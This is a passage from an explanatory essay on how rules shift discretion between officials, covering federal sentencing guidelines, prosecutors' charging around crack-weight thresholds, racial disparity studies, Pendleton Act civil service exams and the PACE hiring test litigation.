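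Defenders of the guidelines can accept much of this. Hofer and colleagues agree that treating similar offenders similarly means nothing until someone decides which offenders are similar. They answer that Congress gave this task to the Commission, so it is reasonable to judge sentences by the Commission's list of relevant factors. Otherwise judges would choose different factors or weigh the same ones differently, and sentences would again depend on which judge heard the case.

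Studies that compare judges who receive cases at random also avoid one of Alschuler's complaints about method, because they don't need to match cases. In its 1991 evaluation, the Commission matched old and new cases on the factors that the guidelines used, such as drug quantity, and reported that matched cases now received more similar sentences. Alschuler objected that this method built in the result, since judges in 1985 could hardly have followed guidelines that did not yet exist.

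Random assignment also weakens Alschuler's warning that the way judges applied the rules could conceal disparity. Suppose one judge rarely finds that a defendant directed anyone, and a colleague often does. Their average sentences will differ, and comparing them will reveal this even if both judges always stay inside the official range. The comparison would miss only pattern noise in such findings.

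The defenders' reply does not justify counting the weight of sugar cubes in LSD sentences. If one judge would have counted it and another would have ignored it, a binding rule made them consistent by requiring both to count it, which was wrong. The reply is strongest where the rule is reasonable or somebody can correct it. The Commission later amended the LSD guideline to count doses, but the weight of the carrier still counted towards the mandatory minimum. The Commission tried to change the crack rule after eight years, but Congress left it in place for another fifteen. During that time, a judge not bound by the rule could at least have declined to repeat the error.

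### The guidelines in 2026

Congress never restored binding guidelines, and few judges wanted it to. In a 2010 survey cited by Baron-Evans and Stith, 75 per cent of trial judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing. Only 3 per cent chose the old binding system, and 8 per cent chose having no guidelines. Judges have an interest in their own freedom, so the more informative result may be that so few wanted to abandon the guidelines.

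The U.S. Sentencing Commission took twenty years to rewrite its manual to match. In November 2025 it removed departures, which judges had largely abandoned in favour of variances, and reduced the process to two steps. Judges now calculate the range and then consider the factors that Congress listed. The Commission meant the change to be "outcome neutral". Judges may still rely on any fact that used to justify a departure, but they have lost a set of official instructions about when such facts should count.

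The amendments of November 2026 are modest too. The Commission deleted 26 of its 298 specific offence characteristics because nobody had used them in five years. A new guideline sets out the sentencing options next to the table to draw attention to the choice between prison, probation and fines, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Options* (2026) explains. The largest practical change may be the adjustment of the money tables for inflation, the first since 2015. Without such adjustments, a rule with fixed dollar amounts grows harsher as prices rise, even though nobody has decided that it should. The importer's $300,000 would have given him a range of 27–33 months under the 2025 table, compared with 21–27 months under the new one.

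The Commission rejected a proposal to remove half of the sixteen tiers in the table that sets sentences for fraud and theft losses, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*. Fewer tiers would have given judges and lawyers fewer thresholds to dispute, but would also have put a wider range of losses on the same level, the trade-off Alschuler complained about.

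The newest large comparisons of judges cover sentences up to 2017. The U.S. Sentencing Commission calculated how far each judge's sentences in thirty cities were, on average, from the bottom of the guideline range, and compared this with the city's average. In most of the cities, the differences between judges grew after *Booker* and again after the 2007 decisions. The growth slowed after 2011, but the differences generally persisted. VICE News' *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities* reports a difference of as much as 63 per cent between judges in the same city. The Commission's *Inter-District Report* (2020) found that differences between court districts had also grown since *Booker*.

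In Oklahoma City, by contrast, the spread between judges shrank from 32.1 percentage points in 2005–07 to 6.9 in 2011–17, according to Law360, while their sentences moved further below the guideline minimum. The court had only six or seven judges, so one retirement could have caused much of this change. Still, judges can become more consistent with one another while following the guidelines less closely.

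The Commission measures sentences against the guideline range, so it can miss differences in how judges arrive at that range. If one judge finds that the importer led his employee and another finds that he did not, each may sentence at the bottom of a different range, and the measure will show no difference between them. Yet a judge who rejects the crack ratio in every case will look like an outlier in a courthouse where the others follow it. The published figures are therefore good evidence that judges now follow the guidelines to different degrees, but weaker evidence about which judges treat defendants more equally.

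The Supreme Court is now considering whether courts must defer to the Commission's commentary on how to read its guidelines, and its decision could affect consistency in another way. Commentary can settle disagreements between appeal courts over what a guideline means. In one older case, a drug smuggler had chemically bonded cocaine to the material of his suitcases, and the appeal court in Boston based his sentence on the weight of the suitcases without their metal fittings. Alschuler reports that he received at least four more years than he would have under other appeal courts' reading of the same guideline. The Commission eventually settled the question in a note of commentary. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reports that at the argument in October 2026 the justices appeared sceptical of the case against deference, and that some wondered whether accepting it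 would lead thousands of defendants to ask for new sentences.

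## Discretion that moves to prosecutors and exempt posts

The sentencing guidelines limited what a federal judge could do with the facts of a case, but a prosecutor chose the charge and negotiated many of those facts. If the importer who evaded customs duty makes a plea agreement that leaves out the employee he directed, and the judge accepts it, he gets a lower sentencing range than an importer who did the same thing but faced a less generous prosecutor, even though both judges applied the rule correctly. This is displaced discretion, in which judgement taken away from one official is exercised by another.

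Legal scholars use the term "hydraulic" for the idea that limiting discretion in one place increases it in another. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, quote the law professor Stephanos Bibas, who compared criminal justice to a toothpaste tube in which departures squeezed out of the judge's end turn up at the prosecutor's. Starr and Rehavi think "discretion" is slightly the wrong word for what moves. Prosecutors could always choose among many charges, but a judge who could give any sentence from nothing to twenty years could offset a harsh charge. Under binding guidelines, the charge and the agreed facts largely settled the sentence. The more exact claim is that limiting one official's discretion increases the power of whoever supplies the rule's inputs.

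There is fairly good evidence that the federal sentencing guidelines moved discretion to prosecutors. In a 1996 survey, about three-quarters of trial judges and chief probation officers said that prosecutors had the most influence on the final sentence. Guilty pleas rose from 87 per cent of federal convictions in the early 1990s to 97 per cent by 2004, probably in part because prosecutors could now almost promise a defendant a particular sentence in return for a plea. As a safeguard, the guidelines let judges look into the facts for themselves, but only 8 per cent of judges said they went behind plea agreements "somewhat or very frequently", and a quarter said they never did.

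Many critics also believed that prosecutors would recreate the unfairness that the guidelines removed from judges' decisions. They would be wrong if the total gap between similar people, measured from arrest to sentence, shrank when the judges' part of it did. The few early tests gave their belief little support. Terance Miethe compared charges before and after Minnesota adopted guidelines and found no significant change in racial disparity in either charging or plea bargaining. In Ohio, racial gaps in charge bargaining shrank after a similar reform while gaps in sentencing grew, the reverse of what the critics predicted. Miethe complained in 1987 that most researchers assumed from the start that discretion had moved to prosecutors.

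### Following defendants from arrest to sentence

Most researchers had only sentencing records, which begin after prosecutors have made their decisions. Rehavi and Starr (2014) linked records from four federal agencies to follow each man from his arrest in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*. Their main sample was 36,659 Black and white male citizens arrested between 2006 and 2008 for violent, property, weapons and regulatory offences. The average sentence was 65 months for Black men and 38 months for white men, counting those who avoided prison as zero.

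Most of that difference disappeared when Rehavi and Starr compared men with the same arrest offence, criminal record, age, education and court district. A gap of almost 10 per cent remained in the length of prison terms, although comparable Black and white men were equally likely to go to prison.

The initial charges accounted for most of the remaining gap. Prosecutors brought a charge with a mandatory minimum against 12.4 per cent of Black men and 7.5 per cent of comparable white men, so Black men were about 65 per cent more likely to face one (an odds ratio of 1.75). When Rehavi and Starr also took these charges into account, the gap in sentences at the median fell from about 9 per cent to about 4. The court files often failed to show whether a charge carried a minimum. When the researchers used the Sentencing Commission's more reliable record of the minimums that applied at sentencing,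 the gap fell to about 3 per cent, which could be due to chance.

Gun charges show how much a prosecutor can decide. If police find a gun in a burglar's car, the prosecutor must judge whether the burglar carried it "during and in relation to" the burglary. If so, the law adds at least five years to the sentence. A lenient prosecutor can "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary. Starr and Rehavi repeat a former chief prosecutor's story about an assistant prosecutor who wanted to drop a gun charge against an armed drug dealer. The assistant's reason was that the dealer was "a good ol' boy" from a farm and that such men all have rifles.

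These findings don't prove that prosecutors discriminated, because an arrest code is an imperfect description of what someone did, and prosecutors see details that no database contains. Rehavi and Starr did check the most obvious other explanations. Neither having a publicly funded lawyer, a good sign of poverty, nor mentions of weapons or conspiracy in the arrest notes explained any of the gap. They left drug cases out of the main sample because the charging records did not give quantities. When they included drug and child pornography cases, the unexplained gap rose to nearly 13 per cent, and mandatory minimums accounted for about half of it.

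These figures are also limited as evidence of displacement, because every case came after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory in 2005. They show that a racial gap arises largely at the charging stage, but prosecutors may have charged Black men more severely long before anyone limited the judges.

### How a control variable can hide bias

Controlling for a factor means comparing only people who are alike in that respect. Studies of sentencing usually control for the sentence that the guidelines recommend, since a man with a recommended sentence of ten years should expect more prison than a man with a recommended sentence of two. But the recommendation depends on the charge, so any bias in the charging also affects the recommendation.

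Suppose police arrest 100 men from group A and 100 from group B for identical conduct. Prosecutors bring a charge with a mandatory minimum against ten of the As and twenty of the Bs. Judges give 100 months to everyone who faces that charge and 40 months to everyone else, so the As average 46 months and the Bs 52. A researcher who controls for the arrest offence will find this six-month gap, but controlling for the charge instead would remove it, because everyone who faced the same charge got the same sentence.

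The error can overstate or understate the disparity. The Sentencing Commission reported that from late 2007 to 2011 Black men received sentences 19.5 per cent longer than white men with the same recommendation. Starr and Rehavi point out that the Commission would have reported the same figure in two very different situations. If prosecutors had treated white men more harshly, so that their recommendations were 19.5 per cent too high, the judges would only have been correcting the mistake. If prosecutors had instead inflated Black men's recommendations by 30 per cent, the judges would have been adding to the disparity.

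### Whether *Booker* widened the racial gap

This problem explains much of a long dispute over what happened when judges regained discretion over sentences, because each group of researchers measured the seriousness of a case differently. The Commission said in 2010 and 2013 that the gap between Black and white men had grown several times larger. *Racial disparity in the wake of the Booker/Fanfan decision* (Ulmer, Light and Kramer, 2011) reran the analysis with more conventional methods. It also objected to the Commission's starting point of 2003–04, when Congress had just tightened its control over judges, and added earlier years. *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (Fischman and Schanzenbach, 2012) examined four changes in judges' discretion over about twenty years. Starr and Rehavi used the arrest records they had collected.

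| Study | Main measure of seriousness | Black–white gap when judges had more freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing Commission | Recommended sentence, any mandatory minimum, and whether the judge departed | Rose from 5.5% to 15.2% after *Booker* and 19.5% after the 2007 decisions |
| Ulmer and colleagues | Recommended sentence and whether the judge departed | Rose mainly in the decision to imprison, not in the length of prison terms |
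| Fischman and Schanzenbach | Base offence level, before most adjustments | Fell or hardly changed, except for a rise after 2007 |
| Starr and Rehavi | Arrest offence | No increase from 2003 to 2009 |

The Commission's choice to control for departures is hard to defend. *Booker* mattered because it let judges depart from the guidelines more often. If judges departed more readily for white defendants, the Commission's method would have removed that part of the bias from its result.

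Starr and Rehavi also explain how a gap can appear to grow while it is shrinking. If prosecutors' charges add ten months to Black defendants' recommended sentences and judges follow every recommendation, a study that controls for the recommendation will find no gap. If prosecutors later add only four months and judges add four of their own, the real gap falls from ten months to eight, but the study will find a rise from zero to four.

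Something like this seems to have happened. Measured from arrest, the unexplained gap between Black and white defendants' sentences fell from 12.7 months in 2003 to 10.6 in 2009, a change that could be due to chance. When Starr and Rehavi instead controlled for the guideline calculation in the same cases, they found that the gap had risen from 3.2 months to 6.5 over the same period. The two trends differed mainly because the offence levels of comparable Black and white defendants had moved closer together.

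They then looked for a sudden change in the racial gap in January 2005. Judges' departures from the guidelines jumped at once from about 30 to about 40 per cent of cases, so any prejudice the guidelines had restrained should have begun to show. The gap did not jump and may have fallen by four to fifteen months, depending on the method. However, only two of the four estimates were statistically significant, and the same test gave false positives at four of twelve arbitrary dates. The results are decent evidence against an immediate increase in the gap but poor evidence of a decrease, and they cannot reveal a slow change.

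Fischman and Schanzenbach did find an increase after 2007, mainly among defendants with long records or firearms, where mandatory minimums were most likely to apply. This fits Baron-Evans and Stith's point that the minimums apply most often to Black defendants. A gap can therefore widen because a reform gives judges more discretion in some cases but leaves them bound by mandatory minimums in others.

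*Free at Last?* (Yang 2015) gives the best reason to think judges were partly responsible for the racial gap in sentences. After *Booker*, Black defendants' sentences grew by two months relative to white defendants', about 4 per cent of the average sentence. An earlier draft (Yang 2012) described this as almost a doubling of the gap. The gap was larger among judges appointed after the decision than among those appointed before it. Random assignment gave both groups of judges the same mix of charges, so prosecutors' general habits cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

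Yang found that prosecutors reacted to the judges' new freedom by charging Black defendants with binding mandatory minimums more often. Starr and Rehavi found a similar jump in cases charged just after *Booker*, when the racial difference in minimums grew by six to eleven percentage points, but it faded within months. This is the hydraulic claim in reverse, since when the guidelines stopped binding judges, prosecutors briefly relied more on the statutes that still bound them.

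The studies conflict less than they appear to. After *Booker*, judges probably followed the guidelines less evenly across races, but the total racial gap that built up between arrest and sentencing probably did not grow, at least by 2009. The total gap is the better measure of whether the reform hurt defendants, because they serve the sentence that results from every stage. The dispute has continued, and Justice Roundtable complained in an advocacy fact sheet, *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018), that the Commission had still not adapted its model to these criticisms.

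### Crack cases at 280 grams

In 1983 Frank Easterbrook, a legal scholar who later became a judge, considered a rule that would turn on whether a cocaine sale exceeded 50 grams. He predicted that people would "change their conduct to take advantage of lacunae" (gaps in the rule). In 1986 Congress made 50 grams of crack the threshold for a ten-year minimum sentence. The Fair Sentencing Act raised the threshold to 280 grams in August 2010. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, used this change to show that prosecutors were taking advantage of the rule, as Easterbrook had predicted people would.

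Prosecutors can influence the weight because the law counts all the crack a defendant was responsible for trafficking, whether or not the police found it. An informant may testify about earlier sales, or a prosecutor may attribute a whole group's sales to each member of a conspiracy.

The new threshold made such choices visible. A cluster of cases at 50 grams proves little, because dealers and officials both like round numbers. But before 2010 nobody had a reason to favour 280 grams, and only about 0.5 per cent of cases fell between 280 and 290 grams. Tuttle compared roughly 41,000 earlier cases with 9,000 later ones and found that the share in that range rose by 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.3 points for white defendants.

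Only 544 of the later defendants were white, so the figure for white defendants rests on about nine cases. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, Tuttle randomly placed white defendants in the band at the same rate as the others, and repeated this 500 times. The racial difference was as large as the real one in only six of the 500 repetitions.

The share of cases between 50 and 280 grams fell, which suggests that prosecutors were pushing weights up to 280 grams. If they had been doing defendants a favour by recording 280 grams when the true amount was higher, the number of cases above 290 grams should have fallen, but it did not. The clustering at 280 grams was not merely a product of plea bargaining, because it was stronger in cases that went to trial.

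Before 2010, the recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams were almost identical across races. This is evidence against the possibility that the later difference arose because Black and Hispanic defendants were dealing in larger amounts. Prosecutors had much less to gain from raising a weight within that range before 2010, since anyone above 50 grams already faced the ten-year minimum. If the old weights were nevertheless biased against Black and Hispanic defendants, those defendants were actually dealing in smaller amounts than white defendants, which would make the later difference harder to justify.

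Tuttle then looked for the stage at which the cluster first appeared. Police records of seized drugs showed no cluster at 280 grams. There was no sign in surveys that dealers had changed their habits, or in Florida's records that the state had begun sending its larger cases to federal court. Prosecutors' own case files did show the cluster. If judges were causing it, those with many cases at 280 grams would be expected to have unusually many at the other thresholds too, but they did not.

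Most prosecutors had no such cases. Between 20 and 30 per cent of prosecutors, depending on the method, accounted for the increase. Each had handled few crack cases, so the evidence against any individual is weak. But prosecutors whose cases clustered at 280 grams had also had more cases at 50 grams under the old law. Those who moved to another district tended to continue the practice, and their new colleagues began to do the same.

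The prosecutors' motives are less certain. The racial difference remained among defendants with similar education or criminal records. It was larger in states where people searched Google for a racial slur more often, which Tuttle takes as suggestive evidence of prejudice. But the searches measure attitudes across a state's population, and prosecutors are a small and unusual part of it.

The prosecutors' choice of weight substantially affected sentence length. After 2010, defendants with 270–280 grams received 9.6 years on average, and those with 280–290 grams received 11.4. Even a judge who applied the statute impartially would have imposed sentences that reflected the prosecutors' unequal treatment of defendants.

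### Customs posts that needed no examination

In an older example, from hiring, managers could avoid the rule altogether. The Pendleton Act covered only some jobs in the largest customs districts, which collected duties on imports. It exempted the collectors who ran the districts and employees paid below a certain level. Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, found that the districts responded by hiring more people into exempt posts. The share of workers in the low-paid exempt posts nearly doubled, according to their summary for the Cato Institute (2022).

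Prosecutors had moved drug weights above a threshold to trigger a rule, and customs offices hired below a threshold to avoid one. In both cases the officials obeyed the written rule. An auditor who checked only the marks of examined employees would have found nothing wrong, and a researcher who looked only at sentences for 280 grams would have seen judges following the statute.

The payroll figures show that the examination changed which jobs the districts filled as well as who filled them, though they do not show that every additional low-paid worker was hired through political connections. Moreira and Pérez think the distorted staffing helps explain why the districts collected revenue no more cheaply than before. In the posts they covered, the examinations still brought in employees who had better professional backgrounds and stayed longer.

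### How much discretion escaped, and what restrained it

The Fair Sentencing Act also achieved most of what its supporters wanted. Tuttle estimates that it cut crack sentences by an average of about 1.3 years relative to sentences for other drugs. Most crack defendants were Black, so this narrowed the overall racial gap. But among defendants with more than 50 grams, sentences fell more for white people than for Black and Hispanic people. Prosecutors offset part of the reform through the clustering at 280 grams, but this affected only about 3 per cent of cases and accounted for at most 6 per cent of the racial disparity in crack sentences.

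Ordering prosecutors not to choose among charges has worked poorly. In 2003 Attorney General John Ashcroft told them to charge the most serious offence they could readily prove. The charging gaps that Rehavi and Starr measured arose while that order was in force. Prosecutors still had to judge what they could readily prove, and supervisors can seldom check that judgement. Starr and Rehavi add that if prosecutors really had no choice, power might pass to the police, whose decisions are even harder to observe. They would prefer to reduce or repeal some mandatory minimums, so that a prosecutor's choice of charge would matter less.

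A stricter standard of proof seems to have helped. Until June 2013, a judge could decide that the drugs weighed enough to trigger a mandatory minimum sentence if that was more likely than not. In *Alleyne v. United States*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove the weight to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Few defendants go to trial, but a defence lawyer could now credibly threaten to contest a doubtful weight. In prosecutors' files, the share of cases at 280–290 grams fell from 9.1 per cent in 2011–13 to 6.8 per cent in 2014–16.

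The Justice Department complicated the comparison in August 2013 by telling prosecutors not to seek mandatory minimum drug sentences against some non-violent defendants with short records. More than two-thirds of the defendants in the 280-gram cluster had records too long to benefit, so this policy is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Tuttle also found a drop right after the June decision that did not occur in June of other years. When he looked only at the 60 days before and after the decision, the drop was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

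Both restraints depend on someone noticing the problem, which the government could make much easier. Starr and Rehavi suggested that the Justice Department record how often its prosecutors bring charges with mandatory minimums against defendants of each race. They thought this might also help prosecutors who were treating defendants unequally without meaning to or knowing it.

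## Civil service exams and the question of what they replaced

Examinations made it harder for a senator to hand a clerkship to a friend, and reformers expected this to help people who had ability but no influential friends. Whether examinations helped a group depends on how that group had fared under patronage. Poor applicants may pass at a far lower rate than rich ones and still get more jobs than they had before. But they may end up with fewer jobs if they used to get work through political favours and cannot match the middle class at spelling and arithmetic.

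### What the Pendleton Act required

The Pendleton Act of 1883 required the government to fill certain posts through open, competitive examinations, which examiners marked without knowing the candidates' names. It covered about 10 per cent of federal jobs at first and roughly 90 per cent by the 1950s, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service*. It initially applied to clerical and technical staff earning $900 to $1,800 a year in the executive departments in Washington, and to staff earning at least $900 in customs districts and post offices with fifty or more employees. Labourers, bureau chiefs and Senate-confirmed officials were exempt, so patronage continued at the top and bottom of the service.

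Moreira and Pérez describe how hiring worked in the Washington departments. Most candidates wanted to be clerks or copyists and took papers in spelling, copying, handwriting and arithmetic. The Civil Service Commission considered an ordinary school education sufficient, and 55 per cent of candidates with no further education passed. When a post fell vacant, the Commission sent the department the names of the four highest scorers (three from 1888), and the department had to choose one of them. The Act also divided these posts among the states by population, so candidates in effect competed only against people from their own state. By 1893, only 23 per cent of those who had passed in the previous decade had received an appointment.

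The rule allowed open disparate treatment, since a department could ask for a man or a woman. Men received 85 per cent of the examination posts from 1883 to 1893. Under the Act, a new administration could still dismiss successful candidates, although not for refusing to give money or work to a party.

### How the same examination can help or harm

Suppose that 100 working-class and 100 middle-class people apply for city jobs, and that 10 of the working-class applicants and 40 of the middle-class ones have enough education to pass an exam. In a city with a strong party machine, which rewards loyal voters with jobs, 20 working-class and 25 middle-class applicants have political connections. In a small town that a few old families control, only 1 working-class applicant has connections, compared with 30 middle-class ones. If officials draw at random from the applicants who qualify, the jobs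 go as follows.

| How officials choose | Working-class applicants who qualify | Middle-class applicants who qualify | Working-class share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, in the machine city | 20 | 25 | 44% |
| Connections, in the small town | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| Examination, in either place | 10 | 40 | 20% |

The examination cuts the working-class share by more than half in the machine city and multiplies it by six in the small town. In both places, 10 per cent of working-class applicants pass, compared with 40 per cent of middle-class applicants. An auditor who looked only at these results could not tell whether the reform had helped.

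Nor does improving on the old system make an examination fair, if it tests spelling for a job such as shovelling snow.

Real officials weighed education and connections together. Moreira and Pérez represent this by ranking each applicant on

αe + (1 − α)c

where e is the applicant's education, c is their connections, and α is the weight, between 0 and 1, that officials give to education. Introducing an examination raises α. The people who gain are "educated outsiders", who have a lot of schooling and few connections, so a social class gains jobs if it contains more than its share of them.

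### Clerks in Washington

Moreira and Pérez tested this on the Washington departments. They digitised the government's staff registers from 1871 to 1893 and searched for the employees in the censuses of 1850 to 1880 by name, birthplace and approximate age. If a census listed a man as a child living with his parents, it also gave his father's occupation and often the family's wealth. Their main data covered about 25,000 newly hired men. They compared posts that required an examination after 1883 with exempt posts, before and after the reform, so that they would not mistake a change affecting all federal jobs for an effect of the examination.

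Examinations selected men from families about six percentile ranks richer than patronage would have. The share whose fathers were professionals, such as lawyers, rose by five percentage points from a base of 11 per cent. The share of immigrants fell by four points, and the share of immigrants' children by seven. Poor English cannot fully explain these declines, because the share of immigrants from English-speaking countries fell too.

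The wealthiest fifth of families supplied about 35 per cent of the men in these posts before the reform and about the same share afterwards. The next fifth's share rose from about 15 to 25 per cent, and most of that gain came from the poorest fifth's share.

The Commission had said that Black applicants received a much larger share of appointments under the new law than under patronage. But Moreira and Pérez found that the share of Black employees was low before the reform and did not change. A researcher who measured only race would have concluded that the examination did not affect equality.

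Before 1883, each of the four poorest fifths of families had supplied roughly the same share of these employees, even though poorer children had less schooling. Moreira and Pérez infer that poorer applicants must have had better political connections than middle-class ones. Party machines needed votes and campaign workers, and gave jobs in return. Consistent with this, the men hired by examination were less likely to have grown up in Washington or to come from a county that had voted for the president's party. The shift towards better-off families was also about twice as large in states where rich and poor children had the most unequal access to school.

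Moreira and Pérez could trace the full family background of only 12 per cent of the employees. But the registers recorded everyone's birthplace, and the share of immigrants fell at least as much in the full data as among the men they traced. Departments might also have moved favoured applicants into exempt posts, as the customs districts did, yet the proportion of Washington posts that required an examination stayed at about 60 per cent. Another possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that the reform made government work more respectable and so attracted richer applicants. The speed of the change counts against this, since a job's reputation usually changes slowly.

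Moreira and Pérez do not recommend going back to patronage. Poor families may have gained more from a better-run government than they lost by getting fewer clerkships, but nobody has measured whether they did.

### Immigrants in city jobs

Kuipers and Sahn found nearly the opposite for city governments. They combined census records of city employees from 1850 to 1940 with the dates when 408 cities adopted civil service rules. In the first decade after a city's reform, the share of its blue-collar jobs held by foreign-born white people rose by 2.7 percentage points relative to the decade before. By the second decade it had risen by 5.2 points, while the share held by native-born white people had fallen by 3.7 points and the share held by native-born Black people by 1.4. Almost all of the gain went to Irish immigrants, mainly those who could read and write. The groups' shares of white-collar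 jobs did not change significantly.

Cities chose when to reform, so something else happening in those cities could have caused the gains. Kuipers and Sahn therefore looked at state laws that forced cities above a certain population to adopt the rules. Immigrants gained in this comparison as well. One estimate was about ten times as large as the others, and they did not trust its size.

Another design compared cities up to 15,000 residents above their state's threshold with cities up to 15,000 below it. These cities should have been similar in most other ways, so this comparison is in principle the most convincing of the three. It showed no effect on any group, but it used few cities and could easily have missed a moderate effect. All three designs count against the old belief that city reforms generally drove immigrants out. The evidence that the reforms let immigrants in is weaker, because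 it comes from only two of the designs.

### Why the results differ

The system that the exams replaced probably explains much of the difference. In 1880, immigrants held more than their share of city jobs in Chicago, Cleveland and New York, where they had enough votes to bargain with, but less than their share in smaller cities such as Akron and Quincy. Kuipers and Sahn found that the Irish gained everywhere except in the fifth of cities with the most employees. Black southerners, whom officials had shut out of city jobs entirely, gained the most, even under segregation.

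This explanation does not fit the evidence perfectly. If immigrants in the biggest cities had prospered through patronage, they should have lost jobs when it ended, but Kuipers and Sahn found little change there. They also found no difference between cities with and without a party machine, though that test was weak because only seven of the cities had reformed while a machine was in power.

The jobs differed too. A Washington clerk had to pass a written examination, while some cities let labourers present character references or show that they were sober. The blue-collar gains may therefore have come less from written tests than from other parts of the reform, such as advertising vacancies in newspapers.

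Moreira and Pérez suggest that job security could also explain the contrast. City reforms often protected employees from dismissal, which would have kept immigrants in jobs they already held. This explanation is less convincing for small cities, where immigrants held few jobs to begin with and protecting existing employees would have kept that number low. Moreira and Pérez also point out that their registers identify new employees, while the census shows everyone in a job and, before 1930, did not ask which industry people worked in.

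A modern example shows that a test on which one group scores worse need not change who gets hired. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studies an American retail chain whose 1,363 shops introduced a computerised personality test between June 1999 and June 2000. Managers had previously relied on a paper form and an interview. The test added 100 questions about traits such as conscientiousness and gave managers a score marked red, yellow or green. On average, black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below. Managers hired almost nobody with a red score.

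The shops adopted the test at different times, so Autor and Scarborough could compare shops that had it with shops that did not yet. Employees hired with the test stayed 10 to 12 per cent longer, whatever their race, and the racial mix of new employees did not change. Autor and Scarborough argue that a test shifts jobs between groups only if it makes a group look better or worse to managers than interviews did. Here the test helped managers choose among Black applicants and among white applicants without changing their impression of how the two groups compared.

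Autor and Scarborough go further and argue that both the interviews and the test were probably unbiased. The unchanged mix alone cannot establish this, because adding a biased test to an equally biased interview would also leave it unchanged. Their main evidence is a simulation that measures how good employees were by how long they stayed, but people may leave a job early because a manager treats them badly. The company that sold the test supplied the data, under an agreement that required only that the conclusions be factually accurate.

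### The courts and the gap in pass rates

American law compares a test's effects on different groups and mostly ignores what the test replaced. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company had violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, by requiring a high school diploma and a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black people more often than white people, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Background Memorandum Regarding the Settlement of the PACE Case* (1981) quotes the Court's statement that Title VII prohibits practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation".

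An employer could defend such a test by proving it was job-related. The Court added in 1975 that applicants could still win by showing that another method would serve the employer as well with less racial effect. The law therefore compared the test with the alternatives available at the time, not with the system it replaced. This makes sense, because otherwise a company that had never hired a Black worker could defend almost any test as an improvement.

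In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court limited the principle to cases under Title VII. Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had challenged a verbal test that Black candidates failed about four times as often as white candidates. They relied on the Constitution because Title VII did not yet cover government employers when they sued. The Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and that challengers must show a discriminatory purpose. A test could therefore be constitutional but unlawful under Title VII, which Congress had extended to federal hiring in 1972.

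### The PACE examination and the Luevano decree

Two years after the 1972 extension, the government introduced a test that was vulnerable under *Griggs*. It used the Professional and Administrative Career Examination, or PACE, to select people for entry-level posts in 118 occupations. Judge Joyce Hens Green explained in *Luevano v. Campbell* that candidates needed a rating of at least 70 to be eligible, but that in many places only those with 90 or more had a realistic chance. Veterans and graduates with very good grades received extra points. The Legal Defense Fund's memorandum gives these results for 1978.

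| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 45,539 | 6,488 | 2,694 |
| Scored 70 or more on the written test | 42.1% | 5.0% | 12.9% |
| Reached 90 or more with extra points | 13.2% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

Federal guidelines issued that year treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as evidence of adverse impact. Black candidates reached 90 at about one-twentieth the rate of white candidates. More than 90 per cent of candidates had a college degree or would soon have one, so the gap did not arise simply because fewer Black candidates had been to college. If scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in each group, the pass rates imply that the average white score was about 1.4 standard deviations above the average Black score, more than seven times the gap on the retail chain's test.

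Angel Luevano, who had failed PACE, sued in 1979 with other Black and Hispanic candidates. The Office of Personnel Management, which ran federal hiring, answered that people with higher scores did better work, but it had tested this directly in only 4 of the 118 occupations. An industrial psychologist consulted by the plaintiffs called it "patently absurd" to use one test for jobs as different as bond sales promotion and outdoor recreation. The government never admitted breaking the law, and the two sides settled in January 1981, before the trial, so no court decided whether PACE measured ability well enough to justify its effect on Black and Hispanic candidates.

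The settlement, known as the Luevano decree, ended PACE and required the government to look for tests without adverse impact on Black or Hispanic applicants. In the meantime, agencies could directly hire graduates who had a grade average of at least 3.5 out of 4 or ranked in the top tenth of their class. They could also give preference to people who spoke Spanish or knew Hispanic culture.

Abolishing a test, like introducing one, replaces one way of selecting people with another, so the two need to be compared. The Justice Department's *Motion to Terminate the Consent Decree* (2025) reports that white women became the main group hired through the programme for outstanding graduates, and that ordinary competitive hiring brought in Hispanic applicants more successfully than the programme for Spanish speakers did. The department wanted the decree ended and had reason to choose unflattering evidence,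 but these findings came from a federal watchdog's 2000 report. They also make sense, because a grade threshold rewards high grades, which, like high test scores, are more common in some groups than in others.

The government struggled to find a better test. It developed six in the first decade, and the ones that best predicted performance also had the greatest adverse impact. It introduced a new written examination, Administrative Careers With America, in 1990, but agencies rarely used it after the mid-1990s. Some agencies used a later version in which applicants rated themselves on 156 multiple-choice items. This version predicted future performance less well and favoured boastful applicants over modest ones.

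PACE was a minor route into these occupations, generally supplying less than 10 per cent of appointments, according to Congress's audit office, the GAO. After it was abolished, agencies filled nearly three-quarters of the entry-level vacancies by promoting or reassigning their own employees. An outsider's chances therefore depended heavily on whether an agency chose to recruit externally at all, a decision it made before any test.

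### What the government changed in 2025 and 2026

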